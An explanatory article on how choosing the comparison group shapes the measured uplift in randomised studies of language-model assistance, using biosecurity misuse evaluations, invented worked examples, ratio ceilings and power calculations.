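# Choosing baselines for measuring language-model uplift on tasks with public solutions

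## What an uplift study measures and what counts as a public solution

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, by comparing them with similar people who don't have access. Most recent studies test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have run uplift studies with programmers, law students and medical students. AI developers and governments use them to judge whether a model would help someone misuse biology or attack computer systems.

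Uplift is the change in performance caused by access to an AI system, relative to a stated comparison. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the word a misnomer because the change can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting senses of the word: the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between model versions, with no human performance involved.

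Many tasks in these studies have solutions that anyone can look up. A participant who solves such a task with a model might have solved it with a search engine instead, so the measured gain depends heavily on what resources the comparison group has.

### How the experiment works

According to course slides from EGAP, a research network that teaches experimental methods, a causal question is incomplete until the researcher names the outcome, the treatment and control conditions, and the study population. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, for example, reports a trial that screened 87 people and randomly assigned 68 medical students to two groups of 34. The treatment group could use a language model and the control group worked without one. The outcome was the share of cases in which a student's top diagnosis was correct. This was 77.5%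 in the treatment group and 32.4% in the control group, a difference of 45.1 percentage points. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the treatment group and nobody in the control group got the diagnosis right.

Researchers can credit the model with that difference because students were assigned to the two groups at random. Each student has two possible results, one with the model and one without, and the researchers can observe only one of them. Random assignment is the practical substitute for observing both. A coin flip or lottery doesn't depend on talent, motivation or prior knowledge, so with a large enough sample the two groups are similar on average before the study starts, as J-PAL's *Why Randomize?* explains. If students had chosen their own group, the keener or more technically confident ones might have chosen the model, and their results would have mixed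 the model's effect with their own ability.

Groups that are similar on average can still differ by chance. In the rheumatology trial, both groups had a mean age of 24.8, but the treatment group had 23 women and the control group had 19. All 34 treatment participants had used language models before, compared with 31 of the controls. Such differences tend to shrink as groups grow, and researchers allow for them by reporting a range around the estimate. In this trial, the odds of a correct diagnosis were seven times as high with the model, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.8 to 14.4.

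It helps to sort participants, in imagination, by what they would do under each condition. Some would succeed with or without the model, some only with it, some only without it (the model misleads them or wastes their time), and some would fail regardless. The treatment group's success rate includes everyone who would succeed either way plus those who need the model. The control group's rate includes everyone who would succeed either way plus those whom the model would have hurt. On subtraction the people who succeed either way cancel out:

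uplift = success rate with access − success rate without access = share who succeed only with access − share who succeed only without it

No individual's type is visible, but because participants are randomly assigned, the difference between the two observed rates estimates this quantity. The quantity is an effect of *access* to the model, because participants who ignore the model still count in the treatment group.

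Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 distinct studies, 15 of which were randomised trials. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Researchers studying misuse cannot recruit real attackers, so they recruit students and professionals instead. Participants also know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations of it may affect how they perform. Graders can be kept from knowing this. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the experts who marked the answers could not see whether a participant had used the model.

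Researchers disagree about whether an uplift study should aim to estimate a difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested a protocol on volunteers and concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It calls instead for a rich description of how the AI system changes what people do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by contrast, sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the customary 0.05. A description shows where people get stuck, which a success rate alone does not. But finding out whether participants would have succeeded with published material alone requires measuring a difference, and a handful of volunteers is enough for that only if the difference is very large.

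### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and it scores the model alone. Researchers can rerun it on each new model within hours, whereas an uplift study needs new participants every time, so they would prefer the benchmark if it measured the same thing.

A model's own score does not show how well a person will do with the model's help. The person may do worse than the score suggests because they ask poor questions or fail to notice a wrong answer. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice to generative AI might show little uplift just because they don't know how to use the tool. Or the person may do better than the score suggests by tailoring requests, catching mistakes and following up, which was OpenAI's reason for testing with human participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*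 starts from the observation that models score increasingly well on biology benchmarks, but those scores don't show whether novices do better with a model than with the internet alone. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that its laboratory results surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect.

Benchmarks often include a human score for comparison, known in the literature as a "human baseline". *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 of them. A human baseline measures whether the model outperforms people, not whether people with the model outperform people without it. A model can beat specialists on a quiz and still add nothing for a user who could have looked up the answers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, makes the same distinction in its account of its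 biology testing. It uses expert scores to judge a model's knowledge and the most easily accessible alternative, in this case the internet, to judge its usefulness.

### Control condition and baseline

The word "baseline" causes much confusion in this field because it can mean the human score just described, a measurement taken before the experiment begins, or the comparison group itself. Paskov and colleagues distinguish a *control condition* from a *baseline*. A control condition is what the comparison group in a particular study may use, and it identifies the causal effect within that study. A baseline is a reference point for interpreting the size of a gain and comparing it across studies or over time.

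The distinction matters mainly when comparing studies, because within a single study the control group usually supplies the baseline. Suppose one study finds a gain of ten points over people with an ordinary search engine, and another, two years later, finds a gain of ten points over people whose search engine writes AI summaries. Each result can be sound within its own study, but the equal gains do not show that the two models are equally helpful, because the two control groups had different search tools. To compare the models, a reader has to choose a common reference point, which could be a date, a set of tools or an earlier model.

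Active Site's laboratory study has both. Its internet-only participants were the control group, and Active Site presents the whole study as a snapshot of novice performance in mid-2025 for comparison with later results. Researchers sometimes also try to build a past baseline into the control condition. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, cites Anthropic's restriction of a control group to "2023 level online resources", which was meant to keep out AI influence. It adds that such a group may not accurately simulate the right risk baseline.

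### Four degrees of publication

A public solution is published material that is enough for a person to complete the task if they find, understand and carry it out. Solutions vary considerably in how hard they are to find, understand and carry out, so it is useful to separate four degrees.

*The exact answer is online.* A teacher sets a question from an old school exam, and the exam board has posted the paper with its answer key. A student who finds the key only has to copy the answer, so a model can save the student little more than the search.

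*A full method is online, but the answer is not.* A tax office publishes a step-by-step guide to the annual return. Nobody has posted a particular taxpayer's final figure, but anyone who follows the guide with their own numbers will reach it. A model might explain a confusing step or apply a rule to an unusual case, but a patient reader can finish the return with the guide alone.

*The parts are online in different places.* A traveller wants to cross three countries by rail and catch an evening ferry. The railways and the ferry company each publish their own timetables, and a notice of engineering works is on another site. Every fact is public, but no page contains the itinerary, so the traveller has to know which sources to look for and then fit them together. A language model might plausibly add more here than a search engine does, since it can combine material from many sources into one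 reply. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, raises the general concern that language models could make existing knowledge and capabilities accessible to more people.

*Public instructions do not supply the skill to carry them out.* The score of a violin sonata is free to download and gives every note, but a beginner still can't play the piece. The beginner lacks tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice or demonstration and that is hard to convey in text. A model could coach the beginner by text or video, but finding out whether that helps much requires an experiment rather than a written test. OpenAI's graders scored whether participants had written down the tacit details that each step required, and OpenAI noted that its evaluation did not test whether anyone could carry out the physical work.

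How usable a public solution is depends on the reader as well as the document. A paper written for people who already know the techniques may give a specialist a complete method but leave a beginner with a list of unexplained steps. Describing a task's solution as public is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also states who can use it and how long they would need.

### Why publication calls for a comparison group

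Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a model supplying biological information already on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. They ask for evidence of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what exists without it. In the terms used above, a person who would have found and used the Wikipedia article succeeds with or without the model and contributes nothing to uplift, however good the model's answer was.

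The existence of a public solution does not show that a given person would have found it, recognised it as the right one, understood it and applied it before giving up. Suppose 40 of 50 people complete a task with a model. The gain is 4 percentage points if 38 of 50 similar people complete it from public sources, but 70 points if only 5 do. The conversations with the model could be identical in both cases, so neither they nor the published literature can show which case holds. The only way to find out is to have people attempt the task without the model.

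Two widely cited assessments from 2023 had no participants working without a model. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, describe a class exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour about a dangerous biological project. The researchers judged what the chatbots had supplied and concluded that language models would make such capabilities widely accessible. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, organised a hackathon in which participants put malicious questions to two versions of the same model, one as released and one tuned to remove its refusals. Comparing the two versions can show what removing the refusals changes, but it cannot show what having a model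 changes, because both conditions include one.

The anonymous blogger 1a3orn objected later that year in *Propaganda or Science*, which AI researchers passed around, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). The post's "principle of substitution" requires evidence that a model provides information people could not easily get elsewhere. Neither study had a group that used only a search engine. The hackathon's organisers had drawn up their marking checklist from online resources and scientific papers, which shows that experts could assemble the material, but how much of it non-experts could have found remained unknown.

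Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that models make the information quicker to find and easier to understand, and that their claim did not depend on the information being unattainable elsewhere. This is a reasonable account of why people use chatbots, but it compares models with other ways of finding information, and a search-only group would have tested that comparison directly. 1a3orn's belief that most of the material was easy to find rested on a handful of the blogger's own searches, which are also poor evidence about novices. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, one of the hackathon paper's authors acknowledged that some of the criticisms were justified. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the work, said he would be excited to see a version with a control group that had no language model.

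Kapoor and colleagues later marked the hackathon paper as lacking evidence of marginal risk, but stressed that such a gap does not make an analysis flawed. The study did not measure marginal risk, so it does not support the view that this risk is zero.

By January 2024, OpenAI had made comparison with the internet a design principle. It noted that earlier work had shown that models could provide information about biological threats, but had left unclear whether they were more useful than the internet. It recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* was still calling for assessments with "clear control variables".

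## What the comparison group is allowed to use

OpenAI's control group had the internet, but what control groups may use varies widely across studies, according to practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed. Some studies restrict the control group to basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others let it consult human experts or use alternative software. The interviewees found a realistic comparison hard to define for language models because people add a model to the tools they already have instead of replacing a single earlier tool with it. One interviewee pointed to studies of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers had autocomplete and similar aids in their editors before Copilot existed, so its measured effect depends on which of these the control group keeps.

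### A worked example

Suppose volunteers who have taken one programming course have two hours to fix a small web application that crashes when a customer enters a date in a certain format. The fault is in a library, ready-made code that the application relies on. The library's maintainers have published a page that describes the fault and explains how to repair it. A volunteer succeeds if the repaired application passes a set of tests.

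The researchers randomly assign the volunteers to five groups. One group has only the application and its own knowledge. The other four may use the web, and three of them also get one extra resource each: the maintainers' page, an older language model, or the new model under study. All the figures are invented.

| What the group may use | Success rate | New model's gain over this group |
|---|---|---|
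| No outside resources | 5% | 65 points |
| Internet only | 40% | 30 points |
| Internet and the published solution | 60% | 10 points |
| Internet and an older model | 65% | 5 points |
| Internet and the new model | 70% | – |

A report on this study could correctly put the new model's uplift at 65, 30, 10 or 5 percentage points, depending on what the comparison group is allowed to use.

### No outside resources

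The 65-point gain measures how much the new model and the web together help someone who would otherwise have only their own knowledge, such as a student in a closed-book exam or a technician at a site with no connection. Few people who face a task with a public solution are in that position. Web access without the new model accounts for 35 of the 65 points, the difference between 5% and 40%, so 65 points is far too large an estimate of marginal risk.

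Researchers could take the web away from the treatment group as well, so that the web's contribution isn't counted as the model's. The measured gain might then be smaller than the gain for people who would use both the model and the web and check one against the other.

A group without resources is still useful for learning about the task. If half of the volunteers could repair the application from memory, the published page would matter much less than one might expect.

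### Internet only

An internet-only control shows what the model adds for someone who would otherwise search alone on an ordinary connection, with no chatbot and nobody to ask. In the example, the gain is 30 points.

Some definitions of uplift imply that the control group should have internet access. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights that used planning exercises about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It defines material uplift as the increase in capability over what a person could achieve with other publicly available research or tools, such as internet search, open literature and community forums. The control participants therefore had internet access through a traditional search engine.

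The gain over an internet-only group overstates uplift for people who already use a chatbot, because it counts help they already have. It also overstates uplift if participants search less skilfully, or give up sooner, than the people they represent. It understates uplift if control participants use AI anyway. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect more cheating in uplift studies than in drug trials, where control patients probably can't get the drug.

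### The published solution supplied

The supplied-solution group represents people who already have the document, such as a programmer whose colleague has forwarded the maintainers' page. The new model's gain over this group is 10 points. This figure understates the gain for someone who would have had to search, because the researchers found the document for the control group.

The same control can make the gain too large if the researchers supply a document that is correct but badly suited to beginners, who might have chosen a tutorial or a video themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A control group with a written protocol but no web access would have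 lacked YouTube, so the supplied-solution group in the example keeps web access.

### The internet and an older model

A developer deciding whether to release a new chatbot may want to know what the release would change for the many people who already use one. The relevant control group then has access to the web and a model that is already available. In the example, the new model adds 5 points over this group.

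The 5-point gain is too small to show how much AI has helped people who would otherwise only search the internet. The older model accounts for 25 of the 30 points gained over the internet, and those points drop out of the result when the control group can use that model. The 5-point gain is too large if the researchers choose an older model that is weaker than the ones people actually use, or one whose interface the participants don't know. Safety rules can avoid this choice by naming a baseline year or a competitor's model, but that raises other problems.

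Small gains also require larger studies to detect. By the usual approximation, a study needs about 40 volunteers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point gain at the 5% significance level, and nearly 1,400 per group for the same chance of detecting the 5-point gain. A small study that finds no significant difference between two models may therefore be very weak evidence that none exists.

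### The internet and human expert help

A control group that can consult an expert represents people with someone to ask, such as students with a teaching assistant or employees with a help desk. The comparison shows whether the model can replace that person. If more than 70% of the invented study's volunteers reached a working repair with a mentor's help, the new model's gain would be negative, even though the model would still help people without a mentor. This control therefore understates the gain for people who work alone. It can overstate the gain for people whose colleagues would work through the problem with them, if the study's expert answers only a few brief questions.

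Researchers can also make an expert available to both groups, but they then measure what the model adds to the expert's help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a Los Alamos National Laboratory pilot in which researchers randomly divided ten employees without laboratory experience into two groups of five and asked them to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure. The paper describes the control group as having internet access only, but an expert offered help to participants in either group who got stuck.

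One of the five controls and three of the five treatment participants finished on the first attempt. Those who failed could try again after brief guidance. The paper reports that three controls and four treatment participants had succeeded after the second attempt, but it mentions only one further success among the controls, which would make two. With groups this small, that discrepancy changes the gap after two attempts from 20 to 40 percentage points. The paper also warns against treating the controls' success as ground truth, because they had help.

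### Dividing the gain over the internet

A study with all five groups can split the 30-point gain over the internet into two parts:

new model − internet only = (supplied solution − internet only) + (new model − supplied solution)

70 − 40 = (60 − 40) + (70 − 60)

30 = 20 + 10

The sum holds whatever the supplied-solution rate is, because that rate is added once and subtracted once. If 80% of the volunteers with the page had succeeded, the parts would be 40 and −10.

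The five groups don't establish that the 20 points are the value of finding the solution and the 10 points the value of understanding it. The 20 points include more than finding, because volunteers who receive the page also know that it is the right one and have more time for the repair, since they don't have to search.

The 10 points are harder to interpret, because the researchers did not give the new-model group the page. Some people in that group may have got a working repair from the model without seeing the page. Others may have used the model to find the page, or to explain it after finding it themselves. The 10 points are the difference between people who have a model and people who have a document, so they do not measure how much the model helps someone understand the document.

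Measuring that requires a group with both the page and the new model. If that group's success rate were 70%, the model would add 10 points for people who have the page and 30 points for people who don't. Having the page would reduce the model's gain by 20 points, as one would expect if most of the gain came from sparing people the search. If the rate were 90%, the model would add 30 points whether or not people had the page, and it would be wrong to attribute 20 of them to finding the page. The original five groups give the same split, 20 and 10, in both cases.

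*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a real study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, included a long design task based on a published paper. Novices received that paper whether or not they could use language models. The researchers describe the results as closer to a test of interpreting a paper than of searching the literature, and they think that supplying the paper probably reduced the uplift. That is plausible, but the invented figures show that supplying the paper doesn't have to reduce uplift, and the study could have tested this only by adding a pair of groups without the paper.

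Gupta and colleagues also vary the starting material, with some people using the model to plan from scratch and others using it to revise their own draft. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Another planned without the model and then left, and a third used the model from the outset. The researchers call the gain from planning with the model from scratch "generative uplift" and estimate it by comparing the third group's plans with all the first-day plans made without the model. They call the first group's improvement between its two days "revisionist uplift".

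This design shows whether a model is more useful for starting a plan or for improving one, which a single internet-only comparison cannot show. But the revisionist estimate also includes any improvement that people would have made with another day of ordinary searching, because nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. A group that revised with the search engine alone would separate the model's effect from the effect of the extra day.

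### Rules that change an internet-only group

*STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that a control group with basic internet access still leaves researchers "many degrees of freedom". Two studies can both call their control groups internet-only and still impose quite different conditions on them.

Time limits can change the measured gain. In the invented study, volunteers in the internet-only group may spend an hour looking for the maintainers' page, while the model group skips most of that search. A two-hour limit would therefore lower the internet-only group's success rate more. With a full day, that group's success rate might rise from 40% to 60% and the new-model group's only from 70% to 75%, which would halve the gain to 15 points. Active Site's participants had 39 four-hour sessions and were not allowed to study for the tasks at home. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping cells alive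 and growing, the model group succeeded about six days earlier than the internet group, so a shorter or longer trial might have shown a different gap in success rates.

The Los Alamos paper argues that a study can't reveal uplift if most of the control group can finish the task, so it recommends adding obstacles such as limited time, incomplete reagents or mislabelled samples. A control group that nearly always succeeds does leave little room for improvement. But if published material is enough to get most people through a task, a small gain is the correct result for that task. Adding obstacles creates a harder task, and a larger gain on it matters only if the people of concern would face similar obstacles.

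Time limits affect expert comparison groups too. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices with language models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues, but they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and might well have scored higher with half a day.

Participants' search skill can change the result even when the rules stay the same. A volunteer who pastes the exact error message into a search engine may find the maintainers' page within a minute, while one who describes the crash in everyday words may never find it. A short lesson in searching could raise the internet-only group's success rate. Active Site gave everyone a four-hour course in using language models before assigning them to groups. This evened out participants' familiarity with the models but was of little use to those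 assigned to work without one. A course of the same length on finding and judging laboratory protocols might have helped the internet-only group more.

Payment affects how long people persist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends an hourly rate with bonuses for reaching milestones, because many of the people misuse studies try to represent are highly motivated. Its guidance on human baselines also warns that poorly motivated participants can produce an artificially low baseline, which would overstate a model's risk. The same could happen in an internet-only group, since reading through search results probably takes more patience than questioning a chatbot.

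Paskov and colleagues point out that larger rewards imitate real motivation but also give control participants a reason to cheat. Scale AI and SecureBio paid most participants on the written tasks by the hour with no reward for performance, and the researchers argue that they had little or no incentive to use a forbidden model. Hourly pay without a performance reward makes the comparison cleaner, but it may leave both groups less motivated than the people they represent.

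Whether the comparison group may ask questions online also affects the measured uplift. Active Site's internet group could read discussion forums but could not post, comment or vote, and the study blocked email and messaging, because it was meant to simulate a novice who learns laboratory skills without outside help. The same rule would not suit the software example, where a programmer who is stuck would normally post the error message and might get a reply from a maintainer within the hour. Banning posts there would make the control group too weak and overstate the model's uplift, but allowing them would make the internet-only group similar to one with expert help.

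Even with such detailed rules, researchers may not know in advance how an internet-only group will perform, and its success rate can vary widely between tasks in the same study. Active Site planned its trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core sequence of tasks, and the experts and forecasters it surveyed predicted 12.0%. Only 6.6% did. In cell culture, 55.3% of the same group succeeded, far more than the team had expected.

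Readers often can't tell what conditions participants worked under. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that when developers report their tests in model cards, they often don't say whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. The interviewees wanted researchers to state which earlier technology or way of working the model displaces and, where feasible, to adopt standard sets of permitted tools for common settings such as academic research and professional services. They did not recommend one control group for every study, because the choice depends on the research question and on the threshold that the result will inform.

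*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a template sentence for reporting results, which includes what the treatment group was compared with. For the invented study, it might read: "Among volunteers who had taken one programming course, access to the new model raised the success rate by 30 percentage points compared with two hours of web search with no AI and no posting on forums."

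## How the comparison group's success rate changes the measured gain

Researchers could report the invented study's result as a gain of 30 percentage points, but they often report a ratio instead. Ratios are even more sensitive than differences to the comparison group's success rate.

### Three measures of one result

Let T be the treatment group's success rate and C the control group's. Three measures are in common use:

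difference in success rates = T − C

success ratio = T / C

odds ratio = [T / (1 − T)] / [C / (1 − C)]

The odds of success are the number of people who succeed for each person who fails. At a success rate of 70%, seven people succeed for every three who fail, so the odds are 7/3, or about 2.33. In the table, the treatment group's success rate stays at 70% and only the control group's rate changes.

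| Control success rate | Difference | Success ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65 points | 14 | 44.3 |
| 40% | 30 points | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 10 points | 1.17 | 1.56 |

People with the model do equally well in every row, yet the success ratio falls from 14 to 1.17.

Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio for a success ratio. In the rheumatology trial, the odds of a correct diagnosis were seven times as high with the model, but the share of correct diagnoses was 2.4 times as high. The two measures nearly agree when success is rare in both groups. If 1% of controls and 2% of the treatment group succeed, the success ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02.

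### The ceiling on the success ratio

No group can do better than 100%, so T is at most 1. Dividing both sides by C gives the largest success ratio a study can produce:

T / C ≤ 1 / C

If 5% of the control group succeeds, the ratio can't exceed 20. At 40% the ceiling is 2.5, and at 60% it is 1.67. So a study can reach a threshold of k only if the control group's success rate is 1/k or lower. A threshold of 5, for example, requires a control rate of 20% or less.

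The difference also has a maximum, 1 − C. The odds ratio has no maximum because the odds grow without limit as T approaches 100%, but when T is near 100%, one person's result can change the ratio a lot. If 48 of 50 people succeed, the odds are 24, and one more success raises them to 49.

An easily found public solution raises C, the control group's success rate, and so lowers the highest possible success ratio. If 80% of the control group finds the solution and carries it out, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, even with a perfect model. The low ratio misleads only when researchers use the task as a stand-in for a harder one. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but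 the internet-only participants did surprisingly well on every task, so the model could add little. Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

### When almost nobody succeeds

A very hard task causes the opposite problem. The ceiling on the ratio is high, but too few people succeed to measure it reliably. Only 6.6% of Active Site's internet group, for example, completed the core laboratory sequence. Suppose the true success rates are 1% without a model and 2% with it. The median study that Paskov and colleagues examined would have 55 people per group if split evenly, so the expected number of successes would be about 1 with the model and 0.5 without it. More than half the time, nobody in the control group would succeed, and calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero. In the rheumatology trial, none of the controls diagnosed the rare disease, so the difference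 between the groups is clear but the ratio is undefined.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a gain of a given size if the gain is real. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the usual approximation for the number of participants in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [T(1 − T) + C(1 − C)] / (T − C)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The terms in square brackets measure how much results vary from person to person. The gain is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

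| Control success rate | Treatment success rate | Success ratio | Participants per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 2,316 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 432 |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 79 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 20 |
| 60% | 70% | 1.17 | 354 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.06 | 432 |

The model doubles the success rate in each of the first four rows, yet the study needs over a hundred times as many people at the bottom of the scale as in the middle. The rows for 5% and 90% need the same number because they mirror each other: in one the model doubles successes from 5% to 10%, and in the other it halves failures from 10% to 5%. (The approximation is crude when successes are this rare, so the figure of 2,316 is good only as an order of magnitude.)

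With 55 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to about 23%, or from 60% to about 83%. It would probably miss a much smaller rise.

When almost nobody completes a task, evaluators can score partial progress to measure differences among those who fail. Anthropic's trials of written planning do this.

### Anthropic's written planning trials

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 outside participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude with research tools and no safeguards, but got no guidance on how to use the model or its tools. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

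The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports uplift of 1.70× and 2.53×, which are ratios of average scores, not of success rates. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so the success rate would have been zero in every group if success meant a plan with no critical failures.

Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that uplift of 5× or more, or "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk, while uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable. The trial could not have reached the 5× threshold because the control group scored 25%, which limited uplift to 4× even if the treatment group got full marks on every plan. Anthropic does not define raw uplift where it sets the threshold. If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, the maximum was 0.75, which is also below the threshold.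 If it means the assisted group's own score, 0.8 was attainable, and the Opus 4 group reached 0.63.

The 2.8× threshold was reachable because it corresponds to a score of 70%, and the Opus 4 group came within seven points of it. Anthropic judged this close enough that it could not rule out the need for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them. The unreachable 5× threshold therefore did not distort this decision. But readers who compare the group's 2.53× gain with 5× will think the model is much further from the danger level than they would if they knew that the maximum possible gain was 4×.

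The control score is uncertain. Anthropic reports 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for Opus 4, but doesn't say what kind of margins these are. If the true control average were 38%, the ceiling would be 2.6×, and no model could have exceeded even the lower threshold. If it were 12%, the ceiling would be 8.3×. By a rough calculation, the Opus 4 ratio is between 1.4× and 4.4× if the margins are 95% confidence intervals, and between 1.7× and 3.6× if they are standard deviations in groups of nine. Both ranges include 2.8×, so the trial can't show whether the model was above or below that threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites this trial as a test that can provide valuable information, but warns that its value may be limited if outsiders cannot scrutinise the method.

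Anthropic calls its choice of thresholds conservative because a written plan leaves out obstacles such as laboratory skill and access to materials. If a model helps more on paper than in practice, a written trial would cross the 2.8× limit sooner than real attempts would, so the reasoning holds for that limit. It doesn't hold for the 5× limit, because a written trial with controls at 25% can show at most a fourfold increase, while real attempts that succeed 1% of the time without a model could show a fivefold increase.

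By April 2026, Anthropic had used a benchmark that doesn't depend on the control group. In a trial reported in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure with a published method. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. The rubric had 96 points and 18 critical steps, and an error in any critical step would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the Mythos Preview group had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. That group averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

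A limit of 1.8 failures can be met whatever the control group scores. But meeting it would not show uplift, because people with only the internet might also meet it when the method is published. Anthropic does separately report that the Mythos Preview protocols were significantly better than the internet-only group's.

The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also includes an internet-only group, in a planning exercise about novel chemical agents. Seven chemists with PhDs had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group but doesn't give either group's scores. With three controls, each person's result changes the group's success rate by 33 percentage points. If the outcome had been simple success or failure, an exact test could have found a significant gain at the 5% level only if all three controls failed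 and at least six of the other seven succeeded. Rubric scores carry more information, but three people still give a poor estimate of what chemists can do with the internet.

In the main team exercise of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026), every team had the model. The task was to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart. This suggests that the model made up for much of the generalists' missing knowledge. The exercise doesn't give a value for C, so none of the three measures can be calculated.

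Seven of the nine participants who gave ratings thought the task impossible without the model. They were in effect guessing that C is zero, and such guesses can be far off, as they were in Active Site's study. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. Anthropic (2026) used only automated tests to assess the chemical and biological capabilities of the small model Claude Haiku 5.5.

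### Carrying a result over to people with a different starting rate

A misuse study's control group may succeed far more often, or far less often, than the people the study is meant to represent. Anyone applying the result to those people must choose which measure of the gain to carry over. Philosophers of medicine have argued about the same choice for drugs, and *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* sets out the dispute.

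Sprenger and Stegenga argued in 2017 that medical research should always report absolute effects, meaning differences. Their case rests on a rule for choosing between two treatments. The dearer treatment is worth choosing if:

T − C > extra cost / value of a recovery

If the more expensive of two treatments costs 1 unit more and a recovery is worth 20 units, it is worth choosing only if it raises the recovery rate by more than 5 percentage points. Knowing that it doubles the recovery rate isn't enough to decide, because the rise could be from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 100%. Jäntgen showed in 2023 that when two treatments come from separate trials with different control groups, the differences in recovery rates aren't enough to choose between them either, and one also needs the control groups' rates. The same holds for two language models tested in separate uplift studies.

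The paper accepts this reasoning but objects that it assumes the measured difference applies to the patient in question. Its counterexample is a trial of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Playing a round adds 16.5 percentage points to the risk of death for people with a 1% risk of dying from other causes during the trial, but only 15 points for people with a 10% risk. The gun works the same way for everyone, but more of the people it kills in the second group would have died anyway. In both groups, playing multiplies the survival rate by five sixths. The statistician Mindel Sheps noticed in the 1950s that when something can only raise the chance of an outcome, the ratio of the rates of *avoiding* the outcome is the measure least affected by the starting rate.

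For a model that helps some people and hinders nobody, the corresponding measure is the failure ratio, (1 − T) / (1 − C). If success rises from 40% to 70%, failure falls from 60% to 30%, so the failure ratio is 0.5 and half of the people who would have failed without the model succeed with it. The next table shows the success rates with the model that this result predicts for two other populations.

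| Measure assumed constant | Value in the study | Prediction if 5% succeed without the model | Prediction if 80% succeed without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 30 points | 35% | 110% (impossible) |
| Success ratio | 1.75 | 8.75% | 140% (impossible) |
| Odds ratio | 3.5 | 15.6% | 93.3% |
| Failure ratio | 0.5 | 52.5% | 90% |

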